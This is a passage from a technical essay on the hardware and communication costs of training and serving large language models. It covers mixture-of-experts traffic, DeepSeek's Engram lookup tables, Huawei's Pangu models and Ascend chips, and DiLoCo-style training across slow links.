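| Nemotron 3 Super | 1,024 | 22 of 512 | 2,688 | 68 | 3,584 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2,048 | 22 of 512 | 5,120 | 135 | 6,827 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,584 | 16 of 896 | 3,072 | 172 | 6,144 |

The figures for Nemotron assume two matrices per expert instead of three, as in NVIDIA's test models, which use a simpler activation function (squared ReLU). Using two matrices cuts computation by a third for the same traffic, so the rule becomes 4d/3.

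K3 sends vectors half as long as Kimi K2's to twice as many experts, so the amount of data sent per token in each layer is the same. Moonshot also widened the experts from K2's 2,048 to 3,072 (*GC-MoE K3*, 2026), so they do 50% more arithmetic per byte sent.

Even so, a slow or badly configured network can delay K3's experts. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control on MoE* (2026) simulates inference with 192 combinations of server layout, parallelism and network settings. On average, communication accounted for 89% of K3's running time and 96% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. But these averages include many poor configurations. K3's fastest run took 0.23 seconds, compared with a mean of 1.29. Communication and computation times add up exactly to the total, so the simulation either does not overlap them or counts only the communication time that does not overlap with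 computation.

Another proposal, *Multi-Head LatentMoE and Head Parallel* (Cui, Jackson and colleagues, 2026), makes traffic independent of the number of experts per token. Every chip also sends the same amount of data, so popular experts do not create uneven traffic. The paper reports training up to 1.61 times as fast as with ordinary expert parallelism, with the same model quality. A version with experts half the size performed better than the standard model but trained only 1.11 times as fast.

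### Models sized to fit memory

Using more experts also takes more memory, unless each one gets smaller as in LatentMoE. For some models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the memory capacity of one chip determines the total size. The model's roughly 120 billion parameters would take 240 GB in BF16 or 120 GB in FP8, too much for one 80 GB chip. In MXFP4, each weight takes 4.25 bits, including its share of the scale, so the whole model takes about 64 GB. That leaves about 16 GB for the KV cache and activations, so one chip can serve the model without links to other chips.

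Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) found in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* that an MoE can do better than a dense model when both memory and training compute are fixed. Dense models are usually thought to make better use of limited memory because they have no idle experts to store. The researchers ran more than 280 experiments and fitted a formula that predicts quality from the number of active parameters, the number of experts and the amount of training data.

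This is possible because an MoE uses only some of its parameters for each token. An MoE with 5 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, takes up as much memory as a dense model with 5 billion parameters. But it needs only a fifth of the arithmetic per token, so the same compute can train it on five times as much data. The advantage depends on having enough good data. The largest models in the experiments had only 5 billion parameters, so applying the result to a model the size of gpt-oss-120b is a long extrapolation.

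The Chinese technology company Tencent instead studied what share of a model's parameters should be active. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) concludes from 446 experiments that the best share falls as the total number of parameters grows. DeepSeek's models have moved in that direction, from 5.5% active in V3 to 3.1% in V4-Pro. Sparser models need more memory for the same arithmetic, so a developer following this result will run out of memory sooner.

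### Engram: lookup tables outside the chip

A server's CPU memory is far larger than a GPU's HBM, but experts are hard to keep there. The router chooses experts based on a vector that the model calculates just before it needs them, which leaves no time to fetch hundreds of megabytes over a slow link. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from DeepSeek and Peking University, introduces Engram, a component whose data a server can request in advance.

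Engram looks up short sequences of tokens, known as N-grams, in large tables. It works in four steps:

1. It merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23%.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens of the text so far.
3. For each sequence, eight hash functions turn the token numbers into positions in eight tables. Different sequences may share a position in one table, but they are unlikely to share it in all eight.
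4. It joins the vectors stored at those positions into one memory vector e.

The memory vector is always the same for a given sequence, even if the words mean something else in the present context. Engram therefore compares it with the model's current vector x:

gate = sigmoid(norm(x) · norm(W_K × e) / √h)

output = gate × (W_V × e)

When the memory does not fit the context, the gate is close to zero. In Engram's tests, the gate opened mostly at the end of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great".

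The positions depend only on the tokens, so the server can compute them before the model starts and fetch the vectors from CPU memory while the GPU works on earlier layers. Placing the module deeper would allow more time for the fetch, but Engram helps most near the beginning of the model. In a 12-layer test model, a single module worked best in layer 2, and two smaller modules in layers 2 and 6 did slightly better.

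Cheng and colleagues then asked how to divide a fixed number of parameters between experts and tables while keeping the arithmetic per token the same. The best models had about 20–25% of their inactive parameters in the tables. Models with too many parameters in tables and too few experts did worse, because lookups cannot replace calculation. In the larger of two sets of tests, with models of about 10 billion parameters, the best split reduced the loss from 1.725 to 1.711.

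They also trained larger models on 262 billion tokens, all with 3.8 billion active parameters. Engram-27B has 55 routed experts per layer instead of 72 and uses the freed parameters for a 5.7-billion-parameter table. Engram-40B has the same number of experts and an 18.5-billion-parameter table.

| Test | Standard MoE, 27B | Engram-27B | Engram-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
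| MMLU (knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| HumanEval (code) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

Surprisingly, reasoning improved more than recall of facts. Cheng and colleagues explain that the early layers no longer have to piece together familiar names and phrases, which leaves more layers for harder work. As evidence, they report that Engram-27B's representations at layer 5 most resemble the standard model's at about layer 12. When they switched off the tables in the finished model, Engram-27B kept 29–44% of its score on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. The model had never trained without its tables, so these results probably overstate how much it depends on them.

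Keeping the tables outside the GPU had little effect on speed. On an H800, a table of 100 billion parameters in CPU memory reduced throughput by 1.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 2.8% for one with 8 billion. Both were dense models without expert parallelism, so the test did not include the network traffic that would share the PCIe link with the lookups in an MoE spread over many servers.

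DeepSeek has since used Engram in a large model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026. Its tables have 196 billion parameters, about 27% of the model's inactive parameters and close to the best share in the earlier experiments. The main network has another 552 billion. The model also looks up sequences of four tokens. It stores the tables in FP8, so they take up 196 GB, more than two H800s could hold. For each token, the model reads only about 12 KB from the tables, compared with about 3.7 MB of expert traffic over 40 layers.

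When the model serves users, servers fetch these vectors from CPU memory in the background. In training, DeepSeek splits the tables across GPUs and fetches the vectors for a whole batch before the computation starts. It also keeps the tables in GPU memory during reinforcement learning, because CPU memory is already scarce. Engram therefore saves HBM mainly during serving.

It is unclear how much Engram contributes to the released model, because DeepSeek also changed the attention, the training data and much else. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, V4.1-Flash's base model scored 42.3, compared with 30.1 for V4-Flash and 55.2 for V4-Pro. Engram's tables have not made up for V4-Pro's larger store of experts on this test, though V4.1-Flash matches V4-Pro on MMLU-Pro.

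Alibaba's Qwen team has adopted a similar component. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes N-gram tables that have the same kind of gate and can also be kept in a server's CPU memory, and *NGM* (2026) reports their use in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), Qwen kept a small convolution that mixes the looked-up vectors of neighbouring tokens, while DeepSeek removed it because the gain did not justify a more complicated serving system.

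## Pangu and DeepSeek on Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend chips have a different balance of arithmetic, memory speed and interconnect speed from Nvidia's, and their software is younger. The 910B has about a third of the H800's BF16 throughput and no FP8 support, but its memory and its links within a server are faster relative to its arithmetic than the H800's are.

### Choosing a shape by simulation

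Huawei designed Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, to train quickly on its Ascend chips. Training many models of that size for comparison was impractical, so the company did most of the search for a design in a simulator (Pangu Team, *Pangu Ultra MoE*, 2025).

Huawei first tested small models with about 20 billion parameters and a fixed amount of arithmetic per token. Models with 256 experts had a clearly lower loss than those with 64 or 128, and using 512 experts lowered it only slightly further. Huawei then listed about 10,000 model configurations with roughly 700 billion parameters, varying the number of layers, the width, the experts and the attention settings. For each configuration and each way of splitting it across chips, the simulator estimated the time for every calculation, memory access and data exchange between chips, then predicted the throughput after accounting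 for operations that overlap.

Huawei checked the simulator against two real runs. For a six-layer model on 128 chips, it predicted 3.03 seconds for a forward and backward pass that took 3.40. For the finished Pangu model on about 6,000 chips, it predicted 15.49 seconds for a pass that took 17.20. The simulator underestimates the time by about 10% because it assumes perfectly even work and ideal overlap. The error matters little for ranking model shapes if it is similar for all of them.

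These were the eight fastest shapes:

| Candidate | Layers | Width | Routed experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 7,168 | 256 |
| 2 | 62 | 7,168 | 256 |
| 3 | 66 | 7,168 | 240 |
| 4 | 70 | 6,144 | 256 |
| 5 | 70 | 7,168 | 240 |
| 6 | 70 | 7,168 | 256 |
| 7 (chosen) | 61 | 7,680 | 256 |
| 8 | 66 | 7,680 | 256 |

All eight candidates use MLA with 128 heads, one shared expert, eight routed experts per token and an expert width of 2,048. Candidate 1 therefore has the same shape as DeepSeek-V3, and the winning candidate differs only in having a 7% larger hidden size.

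In the simulation, candidate 7 had nearly 15% higher training throughput than candidate 8, which has five more layers. Narrower models did 4–25% worse than wider ones. Huawei normalised these figures, presumably for model size, since a wider model does more arithmetic per token and would otherwise look slower.

Huawei made some of the design choices to fit its hardware. The 910B's matrix unit multiplies blocks of 16 by 16 numbers, so Huawei made the matrix dimensions multiples of 256, which still divide into whole blocks after a split across chips. The 256 experts divide evenly across 32 chips, with eight on each, whereas 240 would not. The 61 layers, together with the multi-token prediction layer and the output calculation, fill 32 pipeline slots of about two layers each.

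Huawei also argues that wide models suit Ascend because the chip has high arithmetic throughput relative to its bandwidth. That ratio is even higher on the H800, by the published specifications, so the argument would favour a wide model there too.

Speed may have cost some quality. Huawei started from an empirical rule for the best balance of depth and width:

ln(width) = 5.039 + 0.0555 × layers

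The rule gives about 70 layers for a width of 7,680, rather than 61. Huawei ranked the eight candidates by throughput alone, so the search does not show whether a deeper model would have learned better.

### Training on 6,000 chips

Huawei used eight-way tensor parallelism, which DeepSeek had ruled out for training on the H800. This works on the 910B because its arithmetic is slow compared with its in-node links. The 910B performs about 1,600 operations in the time it takes to send one byte, while the H800 performs 4,900. In the earlier example of one layer of DeepSeek-V3's attention split over eight chips, communication takes the H800 nearly twice as long as the arithmetic. On the 910B, the arithmetic would take about 0.9 milliseconds and the communication 0.5, so the chip could do all the communication during the arithmetic.

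Huawei kept each expert whole, because splitting its matrices would have made the pieces too small to multiply efficiently. It spread the 256 experts over 32 chips in four servers. The pipeline has 16 stages.

The expert exchange runs in two steps. First, each chip sends all its tokens to the chips in the same position in the other three servers. Each server then selects the tokens routed to its own experts and distributes them over the in-node links. A token crosses the slower network between servers three times, rather than up to eight times with an ordinary all-to-all. With eight experts per token and only four servers, few copies go to servers that have none of the token's experts.

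Huawei pairs one micro-batch's forward pass with another's backward pass to hide the exchange, as DeepSeek does. Like Moonshot, it uses an interleaved schedule that needs no second copy of the weights. Transfers between servers run during attention and expert computation, and the shorter transfers within a server run alongside the router and shared expert. The two kinds use separate links, so they can also overlap with each other. Huawei reports that 95% of communication overlaps with computation.

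However, communication was not the largest source of delay. The table shows how MFU rose as Huawei added its improvements. The percentages were calculated from the relative gains Huawei published.

| Improvements so far | MFU |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 18.9% |
| Selective recomputation and moving activations to CPU memory | 21.9% |
| Overlapping communication | 24.3% |
| Fewer delays from the server's CPU | 28.2% |
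| Combined operations | 30.0% |

The step from 24.3% to 28.2% came from software changes. The server's CPU has to issue each operation to the chip, and before an expert exchange it has to wait for the chip to report how many tokens go where. Huawei removed some of these waits and queued long matrix multiplications ahead of other operations, so that the chip had work in the meantime. The gain was larger than the one from overlapping communication, although the size of each gain depends on the order in which the changes are applied.

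Huawei's finished system processed 1.46 million tokens a second on 6,000 chips, or about 240 per chip. DeepSeek-V3's training run processed about 1,540 per H800, more than six times as many, for a model with nearly the same number of active parameters. The H800's higher BF16 peak accounts for a factor of 3.1 to 3.5, and FP8 arithmetic and higher efficiency probably account for most of the rest. At Huawei's speed, training on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 117 days, whereas DeepSeek needed less than two months on 2,048 H800s.

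The resulting model is competitive with DeepSeek-R1 in Huawei's own tests. It scored 75.3 to R1's 71.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 64.3 to R1's 65.9 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Huawei could therefore train a strong model on the 910B, but needed far more chips and its own engineers' knowledge of the hardware.

### Pangu Pro MoE: equal work for every chip

Huawei balanced the load in Pangu Ultra MoE by predicting how busy each expert would be and moving experts between chips during training, which raised MFU by a tenth. For the smaller Pangu Pro MoE, it used a routing rule that prevents uneven load.

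Pangu Pro MoE has 72 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion per token. Each layer's 64 routed experts are divided into eight groups of eight, and the router picks the highest-scoring expert in each group instead of the top eight overall. With each group on its own chip, every token uses one routed expert per chip, so the work is split evenly across the eight chips. If the router chose eight of the 64 experts at random, only about 0.4% of tokens would be split this evenly.

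The rule reduces the number of possible expert combinations from 4.4 billion to 17 million. A token cannot use two experts from the same group, even if they are the two best for it. The rule also sends every token to all eight chips, whereas DeepSeek limits how many nodes a token can be sent to. This is acceptable within one server but would be slow across several.

StepFun's criticism concerns attention, which the expert groups do not affect. Training compute depends mainly on the number of active parameters, so Pangu Pro takes little compute to train. In decoding, reading the KV cache matters more than the number of active parameters. Pangu Pro uses grouped-query attention with 40 query heads and eight key-value heads, so it does only 10 operations per byte of an 8-bit cache. A 910B needs 175 to keep its arithmetic units busy, so they would be idle more than 90% of the time during attention.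 Pangu Pro's cache is also about three times as large per token as Step-3's.

Using StepFun's formula and its assumed price for the 910B, a million output tokens at 8,000 tokens of context cost about $0.11 for Pangu Pro and $0.078 for Step-3, which has more than four times as many parameters. Pangu Pro's calculated cost is higher because of the size of its cache, so the gap would grow with longer contexts.

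### CloudMatrix384: more chips and faster links

Huawei also adapted the hardware. The CloudMatrix384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 CPUs through one fast network, so a chip can reach any other at nearly the same speed. Nvidia's GB200 rack connects 72 GPUs this way. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports that each Ascend chip has about a third of a Blackwell GPU's performance, but the full system has 300,000 TFLOP/s in BF16, around 1.7 times as much as the Nvidia rack. It also has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, but it uses 4.1 times the power, or 2.5 times as much per operation.

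The fast network suits DeepSeek's models. Huawei's stated link speed for its next chip implies about 800 GB/s for the 910C, presumably 400 GB/s in each direction. At its 8-bit peak of roughly 1,500 trillion operations a second, the 910C does about 3,800 operations for every byte it can send. DeepSeek-V3's experts require 4,096 operations per byte, so the chip can in principle overlap the whole exchange with computation, which an H800 cannot do over InfiniBand.

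*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow used the system to serve DeepSeek-R1. They split the chips into one pool for prefill and another for decoding, and kept saved KV caches in a shared pool of memory. Any chip can read this memory directly at the same speed, so the scheduler does not have to send a returning user's request to the machine that holds their cache.

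Decoding DeepSeek-R1 used as many as 320 Ascend 910C dies (two per chip), with one expert on each. R1 has 256 routed experts per layer, so the remaining dies presumably hold copies of the shared expert and of heavily used routed experts. The 910C doesn't support FP8, so the model was converted to 8-bit integers. Its accuracy on 16 benchmarks was comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service.

The table shows the measured throughput for prompts or caches of about 4,000 tokens.

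| Phase | Time per output token | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per TFLOP/s of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | – | 6,688 | 4.45 |
| Decoding | under 50 ms | 1,943 | 1.29 |
| Decoding | under 15 ms | 538 | 0.36 |

Zuo and colleagues say that the first two results beat published figures for the H100 and H800, but they do so only when throughput is divided by each chip's peak arithmetic rate. Throughput per chip is higher in DeepSeek's published profile for the H800, at 2,324 tokens a second, or 1.17 per TFLOP/s. The comparison per TFLOP/s also depends on the test chosen, since the LMSYS result of about 2,800 tokens a second per H100 comes to 1.4 per TFLOP/s, though with prompts half as long.

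DeepSeek's engineers calculated that on H800s connected by InfiniBand, the expert exchange alone would take at least 14.8 milliseconds per token. Huawei's system took about 15 milliseconds per token in practice, including all the computation. Multi-token prediction, which the system supports, may have helped.

### Attempts to train DeepSeek's models

Running a trained model on Ascend has proved easier than training one. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips and could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers in its offices. According to the report, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable chips, slower links between them and weaker software.

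Pre-training is harder than serving partly because thousands of chips must work together for weeks, and a fault in one can stop all of them. A serving system can divide users among many smaller groups of chips and restart only the group that fails.

In June 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had completed full-parameter post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. DoNews' *华为昇腾910C芯片成功完成1.6万亿DeepSeek全参数后训练* names a team from Shenzhen's Hetao College first, followed by several partners that include Huawei but not DeepSeek.

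Full-parameter training updates every weight, so the cluster had to hold gradients and optimizer states for all 1.6 trillion parameters. At 16 bytes each, that is about 26 TB, a fifth of the memory of 1,000 such chips. The run therefore suggests that the software can handle a backward pass through a model of this size. It is much weaker evidence about pre-training, which is a far larger job. For example, DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 0.2% of the GPU-hours of its final run. Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were still struggling with training.

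### The Ascend 950: stated and measured performance

Huawei's newer chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same compute die but different memory. The 950PR is for prefill and the 950DT for decoding and training. The table gives the specifications listed by the research group Epoch AI. It also includes the Atlas 350, a card built around the 950PR, with specifications from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*.

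| Chip or card | Peak FP4 arithmetic (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, as announced | 2,000 | 128 | 1.6 | 1,250 |
| Atlas 350 card | 1,560 | 112 | 1.4 | 1,110 |
| 950DT, as announced | 2,000 | 144 | 4.0 | 500 |

None of these figures are measurements, and the Atlas 350 falls short of the announced 950PR in every column. According to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), this is because only some of the dies and memory stacks meet Huawei's targets, so the company sells several versions and pairs weaker memory with weaker compute. A figure for "the Ascend 950" may therefore not apply to the chip a customer receives.

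Shan and Patel also tested a 950PR with 128 GB of memory. They measured latency, the time the chip waits for one piece of data, by making each read depend on the result of the previous one. Latency was about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 blocks of work running at once and 182 with 56. It rose to 391 with 64 blocks, apparently because the chip has 56 vector cores and the other eight blocks had to wait for a free one. Each launch read only 16 KB, which probably fits in a cache, so the test does not confirm the stated memory bandwidth.

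The link speed of 2 TB/s is also Huawei's specification, not a measurement, and it means 1 TB/s each way if the figure counts both directions. At 1 TB/s, and if FP8 runs at half the FP4 rate as on Nvidia's chips, the 950 could do about 1,000 operations in the time it takes to send one byte, compared with 5,600 for a GB200. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's experts need 6,144 operations for each byte sent, so the links could run at about a sixth of the stated speed without slowing the computation.

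The 950 also has a separate engine for communication, which DeepSeek had asked chip makers for. According to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), the engine can move data and add up results without using the cores that run the model.

### DeepSeek's software for Ascend

On the day DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's software could run them. Shan and colleagues report that V4 also ran on Ascend from the start, and that Huawei chips have served part of DeepSeek's own API since then. In a trace of V4-Flash on 16 Ascend 950DT chips, the shared expert's work fully overlapped with that of the routed experts, so it added no time. DeepSeek had also tested its wave schedule on Ascend.

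On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its core software. The main component is TileLang, a language for writing kernels, which DeepSeek used for most of the operations in V4's training. The release also includes DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication, DeepEP for sending data to and from experts, and FlashMLA for sparse attention. In *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*, 龙 quotes DeepSeek as saying that every TileLang operation it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version, and that several components came close to the hardware's limits in key tests. DeepSeek also said it was working with Huawei on a system of 128 linked Ascend 950 chips.

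These are DeepSeek's own statements, and fast individual operations do not guarantee a stable training run. But they address one of the weaknesses blamed for the earlier failure. The code is public, so others can test it.

DeepSeek published its serving code for Ascend on 1 December, along with figures from two hours of real traffic. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives the details for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 950DT:

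- prompts averaged 98,440 tokens, of which 97.2% were already in a saved cache;
- the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds;
- each user's answer arrived at 137.9 tokens a second;
- each chip could process 26,030 new prompt tokens a second at full load.

Caching explains much of the short wait, since an average prompt contained only about 2,800 tokens that the system had not seen before. The prefill rate of 26,030 tokens a second is a better indication of the chip's performance. The model uses 8 billion parameters per prompt token, so this rate requires about 420 trillion operations a second, not counting attention. That is roughly 40% of the 950DT's FP8 peak, again assuming that the peak is half the FP4 rate, which suggests that the software uses the chip well in prefill. The decoding speed is for one user, so it cannot be compared with the CloudMatrix384's 1,943 tokens a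 second, which is for a whole chip.

DeepSeek reportedly plans another attempt at pre-training on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the news to a Chinese newspaper, STAR Market Daily, which cited several unnamed industry sources on 3 November. 东方财富网's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026) says that the plan covers pre-training and that DeepSeek had until then used Ascend mainly for inference. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) names the Ascend 950 as the main training chip.

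DeepSeek is also reportedly influencing the design of Huawei's future chips (Hess, 2026, *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*). If so, the chips will be adapted to DeepSeek's models too.

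## Training across slow links: DiLoCo and its successors

The networks in the preceding cases were slow only by the standards of AI clusters. Even an H800's InfiniBand card sends 50 GB/s. An ordinary 1 gigabit-per-second (Gbit/s) connection between two sites carries 0.125 GB/s, 400 times less, and all the chips at a site have to share it.

Suppose a developer splits the training of a 10-billion-parameter model between two such sites, using ordinary data parallelism. At every step, each site has to send 20 GB of BF16 gradients, which takes 160 seconds. Eight sites summing their gradients in a ring would need 280 seconds. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the arithmetic for one step of a model this size takes 0.8 seconds. The chips would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time. Over 100,000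 steps, two sites would spend 22 hours on arithmetic and about 185 days on communication.

Rounding the gradients to 4 bits would cut the wait to 40 seconds per step, which is still far too long, so the sites have to communicate less often.

### One exchange every 500 steps

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a method that does this. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training. The developer divides the chips into M groups, each with a full copy of the model. Training proceeds in rounds:

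1. Every group m starts from the same shared weights θ. It takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the data, using AdamW (a version of Adam), and arrives at weights θ_m.
2. Each group calculates how far its weights have moved: Δ_m = θ − θ_m.
3. The groups exchange these differences and average them: Δ = (1/M) × sum over m of Δ_m.
4. A second, "outer" optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates the shared weights with Nesterov momentum:

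v ← μ × v + Δ

θ ← θ − η × (Δ + μ × v)

Here v accumulates the changes from earlier rounds, μ sets how quickly old changes fade, and η is the outer learning rate. The researchers used μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the update would replace θ with the average of the groups' weights. This is an older method called federated averaging, which did worse in their tests. Each group keeps its own Adam moments from round to round, so only the weight differences cross the slow link.

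In the main experiment, eight groups trained a model with 150 million parameters and synchronised every 500 steps. They started from a model trained for 24,000 steps and continued for another 64,000. The table compares the result with three alternatives. Lower perplexity is better, and the times exclude communication.

| Method | Exchanges between groups | Relative time | Relative compute and data | Perplexity |
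|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 0 | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, batch eight times as large | 64,000 | 1 | 8 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight groups | 128 | 1 | 8 | 15.02 |
| One group, eight times as many steps | 0 | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo produced a better model than data parallelism did, using the same data and a 500th of the communication. But the last row shows that a single group processing all the data in sequence did better still, so DiLoCo did not use the data as well as possible. Going from eight groups to 64 used eight times the compute and lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

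The interval between exchanges mattered less. When Douillard and colleagues lengthened it from 50 steps to 1,000, perplexity rose by only 2.9%. With an interval of 500 steps, the 10-billion-parameter model above would train for 400 seconds before each 160-second exchange, so the chips would be busy 71% of the time.

### Streaming DiLoCo

In the original method, all the chips stop while the groups exchange the whole model at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) made three changes.

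First, the groups synchronise a few layers at a time. They split a 24-layer model into eight fragments of three layers each. They still exchange each fragment every H steps, but at staggered times, which cuts the peak load on the link by a factor of eight without changing the total traffic.

Second, the groups continue training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the updated version arrives, τ steps later, each group has already changed its own copy. It therefore mixes the two:

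θ_m ← α × θ_m + (1 − α) × θ_new

With α = 0.5, this is a plain average. A delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%.

Third, the groups send the differences in a 4-bit format with one sign bit, three exponent bits and no mantissa, so each value is rounded to a power of two. This is much coarser than the BF16 format ByteDance uses to exchange gradients inside a data centre, but the researchers found no loss of quality when each group summed the received values in FP32. Sending only some of the values at full precision worked less well.

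In a test with two groups and H = 100, the complete method sent 400 times fewer bits than data parallelism while training a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens.

| Measure | Data parallelism | Streaming DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated training time with unlimited bandwidth (hours) | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| Calculated training time at 1 Gbit/s (hours) | 1,097 | 8.75 |
| Loss | 2.45 | 2.45 |
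| HellaSwag (common sense, %) | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| PIQA (physical reasoning, %) | 70.5 | 71.4 |
| ARC-Easy (school science, %) | 44.2 | 41.9 |

DiLoCo also needs extra memory. It stores the shared weight and the outer momentum in addition to each weight and its two Adam moments, which increases the storage for these values by two thirds. The streaming version can keep most of the extra values in CPU memory, because a chip needs them only for the fragment it is synchronising. For a 100-billion-parameter model, Douillard and colleagues estimate that this leaves a 2% increase in HBM use.

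### Larger models and more groups

Charles and colleagues tested whether these results hold for larger models by training models with up to 10 billion parameters, synchronising every 30 steps. The table shows how much DiLoCo's loss differed from data parallelism's for the same number of tokens.

| Parameters | 1 group | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
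| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

Splitting the chips into more groups makes the model worse, but the penalty shrinks as models grow. With two groups, DiLoCo outperforms data parallelism once models reach a few billion parameters. The researchers conclude that DiLoCo scales better than data parallelism.

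The evidence for four groups is weaker. The fitted curves imply that they too should have overtaken data parallelism at about 4 billion parameters and reached about 0.3% lower loss at 10 billion, but their loss at 10 billion was 0.3% higher. The researchers predicted the training settings for the largest models instead of tuning them, which may explain part of the difference.

DiLoCo with a single group is a stronger baseline than data parallelism. It saves no communication, but it performs better at every size because the outer momentum improves training by itself. A developer with one large data centre could also use it. Compared with single-group DiLoCo, eight groups had 1.5% higher loss at 2.4 billion parameters, and four groups had 0.5% higher loss at 10 billion.

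DiLoCo tolerated larger batches than data parallelism, and the best batch size grew with the number of groups. This lets a developer use more chips at once and finish in fewer steps, even on a fast network.

The type of model affects how much bandwidth the groups need. Charles and colleagues simulated DiLoCo without the streaming changes for three models. The table gives the bandwidth at which chips would spend 95% of their time computing.

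| Model | Time per step (seconds) | Data parallelism (Gbit/s) | DiLoCo, H = 100 (Gbit/s) | DiLoCo, H = 300 (Gbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 10 billion parameters | 0.8 | 222 | 23 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 26 | 324 | 34 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 | 687 | 72 | 28 |

DeepSeek-V3 needs about twice the bandwidth of Llama-3.1-405B. The groups have to exchange updates for all the experts, but each token uses only a few of them, so a sparse model does less computation per byte exchanged.

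The streaming changes would help V3 a great deal. At 4 bits, the updates for its 671 billion parameters take 336 GB. Two sites that synchronised every 100 steps, with steps of 20 seconds, would have 2,000 seconds to exchange them in the background, so a 1.3 Gbit/s connection would be enough. It is unclear whether the resulting model would be as good, because V3 is far larger than any model in these comparisons.

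### Training over the internet

Several small companies have used such methods to combine chips in different places. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) lists the largest decentralized pre-training runs. In one, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens. The run used DiLoCo, synchronising every 100 steps and sending the updates in 8 bits. The sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes synchronising, so they were computing 84% of the time.

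INTELLECT-1 had benchmark results similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B's, which Alibaba trained at about the same time with a similar amount of compute. This suggests that training across slow links reduced quality only modestly, though the two models differ in size and training data.

Nous Research trained a larger model, Consilience, with 40 billion parameters. It also developed DeMo, an optimizer that sends large updates first and lets small ones accumulate until they are large enough to send. In December 2025 the Templar network was training a 72-billion-parameter model with SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo that sends only the most important values, at low precision. Epoch AI calculates that INTELLECT-1 could have been eight times as large with the same connections if its training had used 4-bit updates and sent only a quarter of the values.

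Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over slow links. Most of the work is generating answers for the model to learn from, and the machines that do this need new weights only occasionally. They can keep using weights that are a few steps old while the next ones arrive. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, based on a 32-billion-parameter model, with answers from more than 800 nodes. The machines generating answers used four times as much compute as those updating the weights.

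INTELLECT-1, Consilience and an 8-billion-parameter model from Pluralis Research each used about a thousandth as much training compute as the largest models at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects developers to overcome the bandwidth problem at much larger scales, but doubts that they can gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade.

### Google's version without a common clock

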